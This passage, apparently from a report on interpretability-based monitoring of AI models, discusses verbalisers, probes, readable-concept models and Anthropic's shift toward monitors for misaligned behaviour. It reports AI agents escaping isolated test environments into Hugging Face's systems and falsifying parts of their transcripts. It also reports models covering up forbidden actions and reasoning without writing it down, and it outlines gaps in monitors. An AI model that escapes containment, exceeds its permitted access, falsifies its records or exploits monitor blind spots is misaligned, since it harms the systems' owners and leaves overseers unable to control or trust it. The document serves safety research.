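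The method has to wait until a turn ends, so it can't stop a harmful action during the turn. Averaging might also hide a brief event, as it did in the Gemini probes. However, Der and colleagues found that the features kept their quality on turns 150 times as long as the average training turn.

A verbaliser could give a reviewer whole sentences. The best-documented use of NLAs is in audits of saved transcripts, such as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Live use on every token is not feasible because each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing just one token of a 500-token reply doubles the amount of text to generate.

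A practical monitor would therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, for example by having a verbaliser describe an activation only after a probe's score has risen. The description could suggest to the reviewer what the probe had reacted to, but it would arrive some seconds later and might contain invented details. The monitor would also miss any harmful passage that the probe had scored as harmless, because the verbaliser would never run on it.

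Another approach is to build readable concepts into the model from the start, so no separate tool has to find them. The company Guide Labs designed its June 2026 model, Clarity, so that people can read its concepts as it writes. This removes the delay of a verbaliser, but it doesn't help an operator whose product already runs on Claude or Gemini. A readable concept needs the same tests as a probe. The operator has to know how often the concept is active when it should be, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether the model can use the information without activating the concept.

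### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that nobody seems to have read the agents' activations during the incident or afterwards. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation". METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

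Henry sees this as a case for a live sensor inside the model. The falsified transcripts show why a second source of evidence would be valuable, but the incident doesn't show that an activation monitor would have raised the alarm. OpenAI's current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, wasn't running at the time, but the company says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

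The misuse probes described above might not have helped, because they were trained on users' harmful requests and the help models gave. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe works on a model that is trying to avoid detection.

Concerns like these have changed what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

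One reason for Anthropic's change is that text monitors may be becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

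The team also changed course because it had found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce, while its work on translating activations into text was making good progress. Lindsey reports that these tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
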